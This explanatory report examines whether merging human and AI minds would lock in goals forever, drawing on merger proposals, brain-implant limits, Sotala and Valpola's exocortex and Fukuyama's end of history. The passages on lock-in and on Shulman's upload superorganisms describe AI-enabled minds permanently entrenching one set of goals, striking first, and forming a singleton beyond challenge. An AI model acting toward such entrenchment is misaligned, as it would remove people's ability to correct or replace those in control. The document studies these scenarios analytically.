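# Would a merged human-AI mind end history? Lock-in, invention and the open future

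## The worry about merging with AI, and the reply from invention

In a merger with AI, human and digital minds would join so closely that they shared memory, thought or goals. Some technologists forecast it, some are trying to build the first parts of it, and several well-known people in the AI industry have called it desirable. They expect it to make people smarter, or to save them from competing with machines and losing.

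One objection to merging with AI is that it might end history. Human societies have changed their aims many times, largely because people compete, die and overthrow each other. A mind that had absorbed everybody might do none of this, and so might keep its original aims for good. The reply is that no one can foresee what minds will invent, and that invention does not run out, so even a merged mind would have an open future.

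This debate draws on separate bodies of writing about group minds, the end of history, long-lasting institutions and the growth of knowledge, and no single text founded it. The worry and the reply, as step-by-step arguments, are reconstructions from that writing.

### The proposals to merge

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist at Google, has made the most specific forecast of a merger with AI. In 2005 he popularized the term "the singularity" for the merger of people and machines, according to Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024). In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of his 2024 book, he expects AI to reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and the merger to come by 2045. In the late 2030s, he writes, robots the size of red blood cells will enter the brain through its capillaries and wirelessly connect its top layer to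 extra digital neurons on remote computers. Skull size would then no longer limit intelligence, which he expects to grow a millionfold.

Kurzweil bases these dates mainly on a trend in hardware. By his figures, the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation, has risen from 0.000007 in 1939 to half a trillion. That trend tracks the price of computing, not progress in attaching a computer to a brain. The merger date also depends on his expectation that AI will speed up every other field, including medicine, which makes it much less secure than the hardware trend.

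Kurzweil hopes that merging with AI will extend what people already are. He places AI in a line of tools that began when a hominid first used a stick to reach a branch, and he told Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) that machines are a way of "expanding who we are". In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a company that hopes to read and stimulate the brain with inhaled nanoparticles. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that he said at the announcement that he wanted to merge the smartphone with the brain. He also expects that well before the merger, between 2029 and 2035, medicine will begin to give people who look after their health more than a year of additional life for every year they live.

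In his 2017 blog essay *The Merge*, Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, supported merging with AI because he feared conflict. He assumed that people will build superhuman AI unless they destroy themselves first, and he argued that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will fight. He therefore called a merger "probably our best-case scenario" and wanted humans and machines to form one team whose members all care about one another's well-being. Otherwise, he guessed, humanity would be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to a larger one.

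Altman counted a wide range of things as merging, from electrodes in the brain to everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. He thought the process had already begun, since phones and social media feeds steer what people do and feel. Eight years later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he still held that "the merge happens slowly", and expected many people to live much as before while some chose to "plug in". He has since co-founded Merge Labs, a company that develops brain-computer interfaces. OpenAI invested in the company in January 2026, and *Investing in Merge Labs* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the company's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence".

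Elon Musk's case for brain implants is about who will hold power. In Axios' 2018 interview, *Elon Musk*, he pointed to the other primates, which were pushed into small habitats and zoos once one species became much smarter than the rest. He argued that implants from his company Neuralink would in time give ordinary people a share in machine intelligence, so that governments and large corporations could not monopolize it. Only about a dozen patients had received the implants by September 2026. They are meant to provide a faster channel, and Ma (2024), in *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer*, reported that the long-term goal was to raise a person's capacity to communicate at high volume.

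Musk said at a Neuralink presentation, reported by Verdict, that even a benign AI would leave people behind, but that a fast enough link would let them "go along for the ride". In CleanTechnica's *Our Future Will Be Controlled By “Combined Will Of The People Of Earth”* (2020), he hopes for a future controlled by that combined will. He held the same position under oath in April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, when he described Neuralink's goal as "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis", according to Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026).

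None of these proposals calls for humanity to become a single mind. Critics and novelists have imagined more extreme mergers than the advocates have. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), Émile Torres, a philosopher who opposes the whole project, discusses Altman's 2016 remark that the "full-on-crazy version" of merging would be uploading, in which a human mind runs as software. Torres expects uploads to share memories and personality traits until the boundaries between them disappear and everyone merges into one hive mind. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We’re Not Ready For* (2026) observes that Silicon Valley pictures merger as multiplying minds, whereas science fiction from Theodore Sturgeon to Greg Egan has often pictured mergers that reduce their number, in the extreme case to one. Torres offers no mechanism for the step from shared memories to one mind,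 and novels are not evidence that it would happen. But the worry about history is strongest in that extreme case, where a single decision-making process serves one set of goals.

### The worry that nothing further would change

There are other objections to merging with AI. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whom Fortune quotes alongside Kurzweil, warns that after enough changes the person who remains may not be you. Torres doubts that the rich would let anyone else merge. The worry about history is separate, because even if everyone merged willingly and survived as themselves, one could still ask whether anything important would ever change again.

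Outlook India's *The Most Dangerous Risk Of AI*, a popular statement of this fear, names the risk in its title as the "End of Surprise". The essay argues that the future stays open because human cultures are messy and contradict each other. AI looks for the one best answer, so if it came to control government, technology, space exploration and even moral thinking, all of these could come to follow a single optimized vision. Something broke the hold of every past empire, religion and ideology, the essay says, but an AI might keep control because it would not age or die, could copy itself endlessly, and could defend itself in ways no human could. The essay rates this outcome as worse than extinction, and adds that many people would welcome it because a world without wars or accidents looks like progress.

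The essay is about an AI that rules over people and doesn't discuss merger. The only difference when its argument is applied to merger is that a mind that includes everyone has no subjects who might rebel, which makes the fear stronger.

A more careful source for the same thought is Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*. "AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of human mental work, and "lock-in" is an event after which some important long-run feature of the world becomes very unlikely to change. Their list of past sources of instability has four entries: foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological or societal changes that favour new values, and internal rebellion. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to preserve a detailed specification of goals perfectly, and to build institutions that would competently pursue those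 goals for millions and plausibly trillions of years. Their subject is institutions that run on AGI, so the application to a merged mind is again a reconstruction. It goes like this:

1. In the past, the aims and the political order of human societies changed because of rivalry, death and challenge from outside.
2. A merged mind would have no rivals, no deaths and no outsiders.
3. A merged mind could copy its goals without error.
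4. So its future would be fixed.

The argument includes the premise about copying because goals can also drift when nobody tries to change them. Parents and teachers pass on values imperfectly, and each generation reads the old texts a little differently. Software can check a stored copy against the original, bit by bit, and repair any difference. If a mind stored its goals this way, neither accident nor opposition could change them.

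The worry is awkward for advocates of merging because they have promised much of what it describes. Kurzweil wants an end to ageing. Altman wants humans and AI to be one team instead of two rival species, which would remove the largest rivalry he foresees, though perhaps not every rivalry. Musk's "combined will" could mean billions of people who still bargain with one another, or a single will, and the worry applies much more directly to the second.

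Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* gives a chance of over one in three that an intelligence explosion, a very rapid growth in AI capability, will begin within ten years. If explosive technological and industrial growth followed, many new ways of making an arrangement last would arrive in quick succession, and societies would have little time to learn from one before the next arrived.

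The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that nothing besides rivalry, death and outside challenge could change what a merged mind wants. Finnveden and colleagues list another possible cause, technological or societal change that favours new values, and the reply from invention starts from it.

### What "open" means

An open future is one whose important long-run features are still undecided and able to change. Finnveden and colleagues describe the long-term future of intelligent life today as "unpredictable and undetermined". A future can be unpredictable without being undetermined. For example, after the polls close in an election and before anyone counts the votes, nobody can say who has won, but the voters have already settled the result. A week earlier, the result was also unknown, but voters could still change it.

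Philosophers also use the phrase "open future" for a question about truth that goes back to Aristotle. Some hold that the statement "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" is already true or false today, even though nobody knows which, while others hold that it is not yet either.

The debate about merger does not depend on whether statements about the future are already true or false. If they are, it may be true now that some country will rewrite its constitution in 2090, and that constitution can still change. Suppose instead that atoms decay by pure chance and that no statement about tomorrow's decays is true today. One unchanging set of goals could still govern such a world forever. Outlook India's essay credits human chaos with keeping the future open in the practical sense, which is the sense at issue between the worry and the reply.

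### The reply from invention

The reply can grant that a merged mind would have no enemies and would never die. It says that change would come from what the mind itself discovers and makes:

1. Nobody can predict future inventions.
2. Invention would continue after a merger and would not run out.
3. Variety would survive the merger.
4. New inventions would change values and power as well as tools.
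5. So the future would stay open.

Each premise rules out a different way the future could stop being open. If invention ran out, the merged mind would reach technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which all major technologies exist, and there would be no more surprises. If the mind had only one way of looking at things, it might keep making the same kind of discovery, because new ideas tend to come from people with different starting points. And if inventions changed only its tools, the mind could keep getting better tools forever and use them all for its original purpose.

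That last case shows why unpredictability alone cannot establish that the future remains undecided. An outcome can be unpredictable even though it is already decided, as with the votes in the box. The argument therefore also needs the claim about values and power, to connect what anyone can know with what remains undecided.

Several advocates of merger have made claims close to these premises, though none made them in answer to the worry. Altman finds it hard to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035. He suggests they might solve high-energy physics one year and begin to colonize space the next. He also expects them to find "new things to want", and cites how jobs changed after the industrial revolution. This comes close to saying that inventions change values. But his evidence comes from societies of separate, mortal people, and the dispute is about people who are neither separate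 nor mortal. Kurzweil predicts that merged humans will be more creative and able to recreate themselves and their world.

Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay from early 2024, comes closest to addressing variety. It describes merger as a spectrum produced by innumerable separate decisions, and expresses hope for "a great diversity of outcomes". That hope depends on each person being able to choose whether and how to merge, and the essay expresses doubt that a way to opt out will exist. Outlook India's essay is even more cautious. It calls for people to keep several competing systems running and to deliberately leave room for chance, which suggests that variety would not last without effort.

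The worry and the reply can both be partly right, because some long-run features of a world can be fixed while others stay open. These features include who makes the decisions, what the deciders want, which technologies exist and what kinds of art people make. The rules of chess have barely changed in centuries, yet players still find new games. A merged mind might keep a single goal for a billion years, such as the survival of everyone who joined it, and still produce mathematics that nobody had foreseen. Conversely, linked minds with nothing left to invent might still quarrel over how to live. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama's "end of history" is a partial closing, in which events continue after the contest over how to be governed is over.

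"End of Surprise" moves from one vision that governs everything to a universe with no radical art or strange new philosophies, as though the first brought about the second. But the fear of a world without new music is different from the fear of a world whose rulers can never be replaced, and endless invention might ease only the fear of a world without new music.

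## How completely minds could merge

A merger could join minds loosely or completely. In the loosest case, which this report calls linked minds, many minds would communicate very fast, but each would keep its own memories and make its own decisions. A pooled mind would have one shared memory that many streams of attention used at once. Each stream could work on its own problem, but all of them would know whatever any one of them learned. In the most complete case, a single mind would have one stream of decisions and one set of goals.

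Linked minds could still compete with and overthrow one another, much as people do now, while a single mind would contain nobody who could do that. A pooled mind is harder to judge, because its streams of attention could share all their knowledge and still have different goals.

### Split-brain surgery in reverse

Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, asked how engineers might join two minds. They started from an operation that seems to divide one mind into two. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. Sotala and Valpola take the research on these patients to mean that each half then holds its own mind, with its own knowledge, preferences and attention, though neuroscientists still argue over how divided the patients are. A merger would reverse the operation. If engineers connected two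 people's brains with a similar bundle, the two minds should become one, with access to everything either had known.

The corpus callosum contains 200 to 250 million fibres. Sotala and Valpola guess that a merger would need a number of the same order, and probably at least millions.

They expect a direct link between two brains to leave only one focus of attention, because of a theory called biased competition. Each area of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, receives signals that it could interpret in several ways. Connected areas also signal one another, and in each area the interpretation with the most support from elsewhere wins. The winners therefore tend to match, so at any moment most of the cortex represents the same object or event, which is what the person is attending to. With enough fibres between two brains, this competition would run across both, and the same topic would win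 in both. Two trains of thought in the same tissue would interfere with each other, partly because active neurons inhibit their neighbours.

This means a direct link would leave people worse off, because two people who could have worked on two problems could then work on only one. If somebody later cut the link, each would also lose access to what the other knew, except for whatever they had transferred while joined.

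Sotala and Valpola prefer a design built around an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain that would work with it as closely as the brain's own parts work together. At first the device's signals would mean nothing to the brain. The brain and the device would each have to learn what the other's signals predict, which Sotala and Valpola expect to take at least days and more likely months or years. Memories would then spread into the device, much as the brain already moves long-term memories from one region to another without the person noticing. Finally, people would connect their exocortices to one another.

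An engineer can choose how an exocortex works, so it could keep several patterns of activity apart where a brain could not. Many trains of thought could then run at once. They would form a pooled mind with one shared memory, because they would all use and alter the same connection strengths, which are where a brain stores what it has learned. The same hardware could also support a much looser connection. If exocortices had a standard interface, two strangers could plug in and become linked minds for an afternoon, swapping images, tastes or whole remembered episodes.

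The proposal assumes that one basic algorithm runs throughout the cortex, that attention works by biased competition, and that the cortex can move information between its areas. There is some evidence for the first assumption. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the part of a young animal's cortex that normally handles hearing, that part developed visual representations. Adults can also learn to see, to a limited extent, through a display that presses patterns on the tongue. These results show that cortex can adapt to unfamiliar input, but not that it would incorporate an artificial partner, and nobody has built an exocortex to test this.

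Uploading would make it much easier to connect two brains. If one computer ran both Albert's brain and Bob's, connecting them would differ little from adding a connection inside Albert's. Sotala and Valpola still expected the exocortex to arrive first, because ordinary medical demand for brain implants would fund much of the work.

Even a complete fusion of attention might not produce a single mind. Sotala and Valpola point out that individual people have many conflicting preferences. Two people fused into one stream of thought might behave like one indecisive person.

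### How far current implants fall short

Neuralink's N1 implant records through 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to the company's *PRIME Study Progress Update*. AIGazine describes a redesign with the same number of electrodes on 128 thinner threads. A June 2026 tally by Live in the Future lists smaller counts for several rivals. PC Gamer reported that Precision Neuroscience set a record by placing 4,096 electrodes on one human brain. The densest of these chips is BISC, a flexible sheet with 65,536 electrodes, according to Neurotech Reports' *Columbia University Spinoff Raises Stakes in BCI Market*. It can record from only 1,024 of them at a time, but has 16,384 channels for stimulating the brain.

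| Device | Electrodes or channels | Corpus callosum fibres for each one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synchron | 16 | 12.5 to 15.6 million |
| BrainGate (research) | 96 | 2.1 to 2.6 million |
| Paradromics | 421 | 475,000 to 594,000 |
| Neuralink N1 | 1,024 | 195,000 to 244,000 |
| Precision Neuroscience (record) | 4,096 | 49,000 to 61,000 |
| BISC (stimulation) | 16,384 | 12,000 to 15,000 |

These ratios give only a sense of scale, because one electrode can pick up signals from several neurons at once and so is not equivalent to one fibre.

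Sotala and Valpola wrote that closing the gap was "merely" a matter of scaling up and improving existing techniques. The human implant they cited, from 2006, had 96 electrodes. Twenty years later, Neuralink's has about ten times as many. At that rate, implants would reach a million channels in about sixty years and match the corpus callosum in about a century. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and AI may speed the work up a great deal. But Kurzweil's forecast of a brain wirelessly joined to remote computers by the late 2030s needs a much faster route than implants have taken so far. IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability* reported that Musk said in January 2026 that an implant with three times the capability could be ready that year. If that meant three times the channels, the corpus callosum would still have at least 65,000 fibres for each channel.

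The corpus callosum also carries signals both ways, while the N1 only reads them. Neuralink's first device for writing to the brain, Blindsight, is meant to give blind people basic vision by turning a camera's images into pulses in the visual cortex. It was still waiting for its first human patient on December 3, 2026, according to *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* (zhangguanghua, 2026). The N1 currently lets paralysed people control a computer by intending to move. In November 2026, when US regulators cleared Neuralink to start its first large trial of the kind that can lead to approval, the company counted more than 30 participants, a higher figure than in some earlier press reports. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that the implant remains experimental.

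Merge Labs, Altman's company, hopes to avoid putting electrodes into brain tissue. It wants to detect neural activity with ultrasound and to add proteins that make neurons' signals easier to pick up. Its launch statement, reposted by Live Forever Club, sets a goal of increasing bandwidth and brain coverage by "several orders of magnitude" but gives no channel count. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, Merge Labs raised $252 million at the start, but most of the technology it needs does not yet exist in usable form. For example, it would probably have to deliver the proteins by gene therapy, and no current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain.

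Aleph, another company working on ultrasound, estimates in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, and that ultrasound could record a million separate points. A million is close to the bottom of Sotala and Valpola's range. But Aleph's method tracks blood flow, which lags behind neural activity by a second or more, and each point would average over thousands of cells, so a million points would carry far less information than a million nerve fibres. By June 2026 the company had imaged blood vessels in detail through an intact skull, which is still far from reading thoughts.

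Living cells might scale better than wires. In November 2026 Neuralink received a patent on an interface made of neurons grown outside the body. Surgeons would lay the neurons on the surface of the cortex, and the neurons would grow into it. A camera or electrodes would read them, and light would write to them, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). The patent doesn't show that the interface works, but the design is closer in kind to Sotala and Valpola's bundle than anything in the table, because nerve fibres also join the brain's hemispheres.

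### What might push minds all the way to one

Even if engineers solved all this, people would still need a reason to go beyond a fast link. Sotala and Valpola imagine an economist who merges with a physicist. Some problem in economics may resemble one in physics, but only someone who knows both fields deeply would notice. The economist can't just ask the physicist, because he doesn't know which part of physics to ask about. With a shared memory, he could notice the connection himself. This is a good reason to form a pooled mind, but it doesn't give the pair a reason to abandon their separate attention or goals.

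The argument for merging more completely is about trust. In a large group, each member has a reason to free-ride, doing less than his share and leaving the work to others. Members who merged would no longer have private aims to serve at the group's expense. They could also stop worrying about betrayal, since no separate ally would be left to break an agreement. Sotala and Valpola suggest that even minds with different goals might merge as a kind of treaty, in which the new mind pursues both sets of goals. A mind devoted to Finland's economy might readily merge with one devoted to Sweden's, since the two aims seldom conflict, but would think harder about merging with one devoted to Uganda's.

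The other argument is that competition would favor merged minds. In the mailing-list post *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, Sotala (2009) compared a society of uploads to the crew of an airliner. An experienced co-pilot overhears a new altitude from flight control and starts to adjust before the captain has finished the call. Sotala argued that directly connected uploads could coordinate much faster than that, but would lose some of their individuality by connecting, and that they would outcompete anyone who stayed separate. Copies of one person would start with an advantage, since they could trust each other as much as they trusted themselves.

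Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, developed the case for copies in more detail. He defined a superorganism as a group of related uploads who are each willing to be deleted for the group's shared aims. Such a group could save a worker's state at peak concentration, start a copy for each short job and delete it when the job was done. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on quick tasks. The group could also try thousands of training methods on thousands of copies and keep only the best result. Because uploads are cheap to copy, he expected competition to push wages down to the cost of running one. At that point, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid everybody else for computers.

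Superorganisms would also have an edge in war. Shulman imagines a first strike in which the attacker destroys the enemy but loses 90% of its own population to retaliation. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary individuals, but a superorganism could replace the lost copies once it had new hardware, so it might be willing to strike.

Shulman also described how rival superorganisms could form a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams with access everywhere. The organisers would regularly reset the inspectors to an earlier saved state so that no side could use them to steal secrets. Treaties verified this way would amount to a world government if extended far enough. The superorganisms would unite largely to escape ruinous competition, without any of them having to win it first.

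The copies in a superorganism do not have to share memories or thoughts. They are united by wanting the same thing, and can otherwise be as separate as two employees in different offices. One set of goals could therefore come to govern a world of superorganisms, which is the political condition the worry describes, without any minds fusing.

In *Closer to One*, a LessWrong post, amelia (2025) predicts that digitized humans and AI will keep combining until the number of independent agents comes close to one. She argues that a person who made many copies of herself would lose to a being that had merged with many different people, because the copies would all know the same things while the merged being would have everyone's specialised knowledge. Shulman predicts nearly the opposite, expecting copies to win because their loyalties are identical. Neither has evidence about whether identical loyalties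 or varied knowledge matters more, and the answer could easily differ between kinds of work.

Both arguments from competition also need the premise that merging remains beneficial however large the merged mind already is. If the benefits levelled off at a thousand members, competition would produce many minds of about a thousand members each rather than a single mind.

### Why it might stop short

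Some people would refuse to merge. Sotala and Valpola list those who want to keep their identity, those who are ashamed of some of their thoughts, and those who hold other people's secrets. Groups would also have reason to turn applicants away, since an enemy could build a mind with a hidden flaw and send it to join. But Sotala and Valpola argue that minds that don't care about their identity would merge more readily, do better and multiply, until most minds were like them.

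But uploads that refuse to merge could become rare without disappearing. One that owns a computer and can pay for the electricity doesn't have to win in the market to survive. In Shulman's scenario, the refusers in trouble are those who live on wages. Whether anyone stayed out would therefore depend heavily on property and law. Despite its forecast, amelia's post holds that ideally everyone could choose whether to merge.

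Digital minds can also increase in number. An upload who was torn about joining a merger could send a copy and stay out herself, leaving as many separate minds as before. Merged minds might also separate. Sotala and Valpola imagine two minds that merge to promote communism, study it together and discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist, after which they may want to split. Sotala and Valpola leave open whether the two could do so without serious damage, and whether there is a point after which they could not.

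Specialisation is a weaker obstacle. amelia expects it to matter less for digital minds, which would not diverge by living on different foods as species do. But minds also specialise by learning. Damage to the area of an adult's cortex that handles colour vision can leave the person unable to see colour, because other areas have become too committed to their own tasks to take over. These areas still belong to one person, and specialists could likewise belong to one mind unless they came to want different things. Specialisation might do more to keep superorganisms apart. Shulman notes that some training methods may work only on the person whose copies were used to discover them. If so, several superorganisms could each be the best at something.

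The philosopher Slavoj Žižek, who wrote *Hegel in a Wired Brain*, raises a different objection, about experience. He makes it in a 2020 essay, "The Apocalypse of a Wired Brain", which New Savanna's *Has Žižek lost his mind or is he just lost in space?* (2020) quotes at length. Žižek uses "wired brain" for a direct link between a brain and a machine, and through the machine to other brains. He accepts that people might share some experiences this way, but denies that the experiences of many people could combine into a single experience. He thinks a link that included everybody could exist only "at an objective level", as a network of machines that read people's mental states. He calls the idea of a vast collective experience "a dangerous myth", and says that sharing pushed too far would become a nightmare.

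The blog post makes the opposite objection, that Žižek concedes too much. It argues that a neuron cannot tell whether an incoming pulse started in its own brain or in somebody else's, so massive linking might produce nothing but confusion. This is a serious problem for telepathy, where I need to know that a thought is yours, but much less of a problem for fusion. In an ordinary person, neurons in the left hemisphere cannot label pulses from the right hemisphere as foreign either, and this does not cause confusion.

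Žižek asserts his limit on merging more than he argues for it, and Sotala and Valpola's theory of attention gives a reason to doubt it, at least for two brains. Even if he is right, his objection does little to ease the worry about history, which is about who decides. Machines that read everyone's mental states and settled on one policy would create a single decision-maker, even if nobody felt at one with anyone else.

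*The Gentle Romance*, a short story by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, includes several of these possibilities. A lonely programmer starts with an assistant in his glasses, then adds a simulation of his own reasoning, and later gets a neural implant that lets him remember what his copies have done. He and his wife Elena leave their bodies behind and give each other access to almost all their memories. At a second wedding they fuse completely, as tightly as the two hemispheres of one brain, and after that Ngo uses one pronoun for both. The fused couple later joins a group of friends who think together as a hivemind but keep their individual identities.

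The minds in Ngo's story never all merge into one. Millions of hiveminds fill the solar system, and billions of people at first stay out of them, though more join over time. When the couple's hivemind debates whether to leave for the stars, it can't find an answer that satisfies everyone, so it temporarily splits to let each original member choose. The husband finds himself alone in his head for the first time in decades. The story shows that a very close merger could keep a way out, if its members had wanted one, though it isn't evidence that minds would behave this way.

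### Earth and Mars

Signals between distant minds take time, and no engineering can make them travel faster than light. The distance from Earth to Mars varies between about 55 and 400 million kilometres, so a radio message takes between about 3 and 22 minutes each way. That could be a much longer wait for digital minds than for people, because software can run faster than a brain. Nobody knows how much faster, so the speeds below are only illustrations.

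| Speed of thought compared with a human | One-way wait when Mars is nearest | One-way wait when Mars is farthest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same speed | 3 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 1,000 times faster | about 2 days | about 15 days |
| 1,000,000 times faster | about 6 years | about 42 years |

These are the waits the minds would experience for a one-way message. A question and its answer take twice as long, so a mind on Earth running at a thousand times human speed would wait between four days and a month for a reply. At a million times human speed, it would wait between 11 and 84 years.

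A signal takes very roughly ten milliseconds to cross between the two halves of a human brain, and light covers 3,000 kilometres in that time. A mind running at human speed could therefore spread across a continent with no more delay between its parts than there is between the two hemispheres. For the delay to stay as short relative to its speed of thought, a mind running a thousand times faster would have to fit within 3 kilometres, and one running a million times faster within 3 metres.

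This creates a conflict within the argument from competition, since speed is one of the main advantages of being digital, and every increase in speed shrinks the region that one stream of thought can cover. A mind could span both planets if it thought slowly enough, but faster minds on each planet would get far more done while it waited for signals to travel between them. Each planet would more likely have one or more minds of its own. In Ngo's story, too, each new colony becomes something like a single organism, but the colonies don't combine into a larger one.

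The delay is much less of an obstacle to sharing goals. A superorganism could send copies to Mars with exactly the same goals as the copies on Earth, and they could pursue those goals without asking permission. Shulman thought that uploads would have to form a singleton before they dispersed into space, because it would no longer be feasible afterwards. If they managed it in time, Earth and Mars could share one set of goals while thinking separately, for as long as the goals of the copies on Mars didn't change.

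## What it would mean for history to end

"The end of history" can mean that events stop, that the contest over how to be governed is over, that all minds reach a final unity, or that human beings as we know them disappear. A merger could bring about some of these endings without the others, even if minds on Earth and Mars kept the same goals forever.

### Four ways for history to end

Fukuyama has often explained that he never expected events to stop. In a 2002 essay included in Martin Kramer's *Francis Fukuyama and History's End* (2026), he wrote that he had used "History" to mean the evolution of societies through different forms of government. A merger would not stop events either, because even a single mind would go on thinking, repairing its hardware and perhaps sending probes to other stars. Events would stop only if it died or switched itself off.

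The idea that the contest over government could end goes back to G. W. F. Hegel, the German philosopher who saw history as the gradual growth of reason and freedom. Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-born philosopher, taught a seminar on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s that influenced many leading French intellectuals, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alexandre Kojève (1902—1968)*. While Hitler and Stalin were in power, he claimed that history had ended in 1806, when Napoleon defeated the Prussian monarchy at Jena and brought the principles of the French Revolution to Hegel's part of Germany. In a conversation from Mounk's *The Eras of Francis Fukuyama*, Fukuyama explains that Kojève was being playful but also had a serious point. Kojève meant that once people had heard the idea that everyone deserves equal recognition, the rest of the world would eventually adopt it.

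Fukuyama (1989), in *The End of History*, suggested that the close of the Cold War might be "the end point of mankind's ideological evolution", with liberal democracy as the final form of government. In his 1992 book he added that the liberal idea had won even in places that did not practise it. Dictators would still seize power, but they would have to claim to speak for the people.

Merger raises the worry of a similar ending with a different cause. Kojève and Fukuyama describe a contest that ends because one side has the best answer. A single mind could end the contest by absorbing everyone who might have disagreed, whether or not its own answer was good.

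Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, expected history to end in a unity of minds that he called the Omega Point. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955, after his death, he argued that evolution tends to produce more complex bodies and, with them, more consciousness. Human thought, in his view, now covered the planet in a layer he called the noosphere. Because people cannot spread out forever on a round Earth, he expected their growing numbers to press them together until their thinking converged on a single centre. He believed that mind would then break free of the planet.

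Teilhard insisted that people would keep their separate personalities, even though his forecast sounds like one of merger. He thought a true union makes its members more distinct, as love does. His Omega Point is therefore closer to a pooled mind than to a single one. A merger might produce the unity he hoped for, but would not make it permanent. Teilhard's confidence that it would last was religious, because he identified Omega with God, who already exists and draws evolution towards himself. Even so, he allowed that humanity might split in two near the end, with one part refusing to join.

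Finally, human beings as we know them might disappear. Kojève wrote in a footnote that "Man properly so-called" would vanish once history was over. The species would survive and live contentedly, as other animals do, with nothing left to fight for. Fukuyama later applied the idea more literally, to technology that alters human nature. This is the ending a merger is most likely to cause, because a pooled mind would differ from us far more than a child with a few edited genes does. But a merger would end only human history, and whatever came next could have a history of its own.

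### What has driven history so far

In his 1992 book, Fukuyama argues that two motors drive history. Walker's *Notes on ‘Our Posthuman Future’, by Francis Fukuyama* compares them to the two stages of a rocket. One motor is natural science. Scientific knowledge accumulates. In *After the “end of history”*, his 2006 afterword to the book, Fukuyama points out that people do not periodically forget what they have discovered. The age of the steam engine therefore had to differ from the age of the plough. Countries that ignore new weapons risk defeat, and those that ignore new machines stay poor, so science pushes very different societies in the same direction.

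Science alone can't explain why people want democracy. The American and French revolutions happened before either country had industrialised. Fukuyama used to think that growing wealth and education would make people much more likely to demand democratic government, but he told Mounk in 2026 that China had disproved this.

The other motor is the struggle for recognition, the wish to have other people acknowledge one's worth. Fukuyama borrows Plato's word for this part of the soul, *thymos*, or spiritedness. Kojève imagined that history began when two people fought to the death over prestige alone. The one who was willing to die became the master, and the other gave in and became a slave. Riley explains in *Introduction to the Reading of Alexandre Kojève* that the master preferred recognition by another consciousness to his own biological life. But the outcome satisfied neither of them, because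 the slave received no recognition and the master received it only from someone he considered less than human.

Kojève thought that the French Revolution had solved this problem in principle, because under equal rights everyone recognises everyone else. Fukuyama was less sure that equal recognition would satisfy everybody. He distinguishes the wish to be recognised as an equal (isothymia) from the wish to be recognised as superior (megalothymia). A democracy can satisfy isothymia with a bill of rights, but it has to find harmless outlets for megalothymia, such as starting companies.

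Fukuyama's test for whether an order was final, rather than just long-lasting, was whether it satisfied human nature, which he treated as more or less constant. If an order leaves some deep need unmet, it has what Hegel called a contradiction, and people will eventually turn against it. A pandemic or an invasion might bring down a good government without revealing any contradiction in its principles, but an order that citizens come to hate because of its principles was never final.

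### Fukuyama's correction

The test works only as long as human nature stays the same. In "Second Thoughts", ten years after his original essay, Fukuyama called this the "true weakness" of his argument. The Wilson Quarterly's *History Begins Again* quotes him as writing that history cannot end "as long as modern natural science has no end". He expected genetic engineering to create a new type of human being within a few generations, something the radical ideologies of the past had tried and failed to do. Human history would then be over, and a "posthuman history" would begin.

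The biologist E. O. Wilson replied that moral objections would probably stop people from going beyond gene therapy and minor enhancements. The social theorist Robin Fox complained that what Fukuyama called history was only a few thousand years out of millions. Fox's complaint also applies to merger, because all the evidence for the two motors comes from that short period and from people who lived in separate bodies and died after a few decades. It may be a poor guide to a mind that lasts for a million years.

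In Joseph Walker's 2025 podcast interview *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, Walker suggests to Fukuyama that the weak point was science's power to change human nature. Fukuyama answers that his claim was broader. All technology has social consequences, he says, so there can be no end of history "unless you have an end of technological development". He says that heavy industry strengthened centralised governments, for example, while the internet spread information so widely that citizens no longer agree on basic facts. He also says there will probably be a "gradual merger of computers and human brains", though he does not want to speculate much about it.

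Elsewhere in the interview, Fukuyama made an argument that supports the worry. He thinks extending life would be good for each person but a disaster for society, because "if you didn't have generational turnover, you'd never have social change". People form their view of the world when they are young and tend to keep it. He pointed to Fidel Castro and Francisco Franco, who stayed in power long after they should have gone, and asked what would happen if a whole generation did the same. Walker suggested that the benefits of longer lives might outweigh this harm. Fukuyama granted that older people accumulate skills and knowledge, but thought much of it becomes rigid and out of date.

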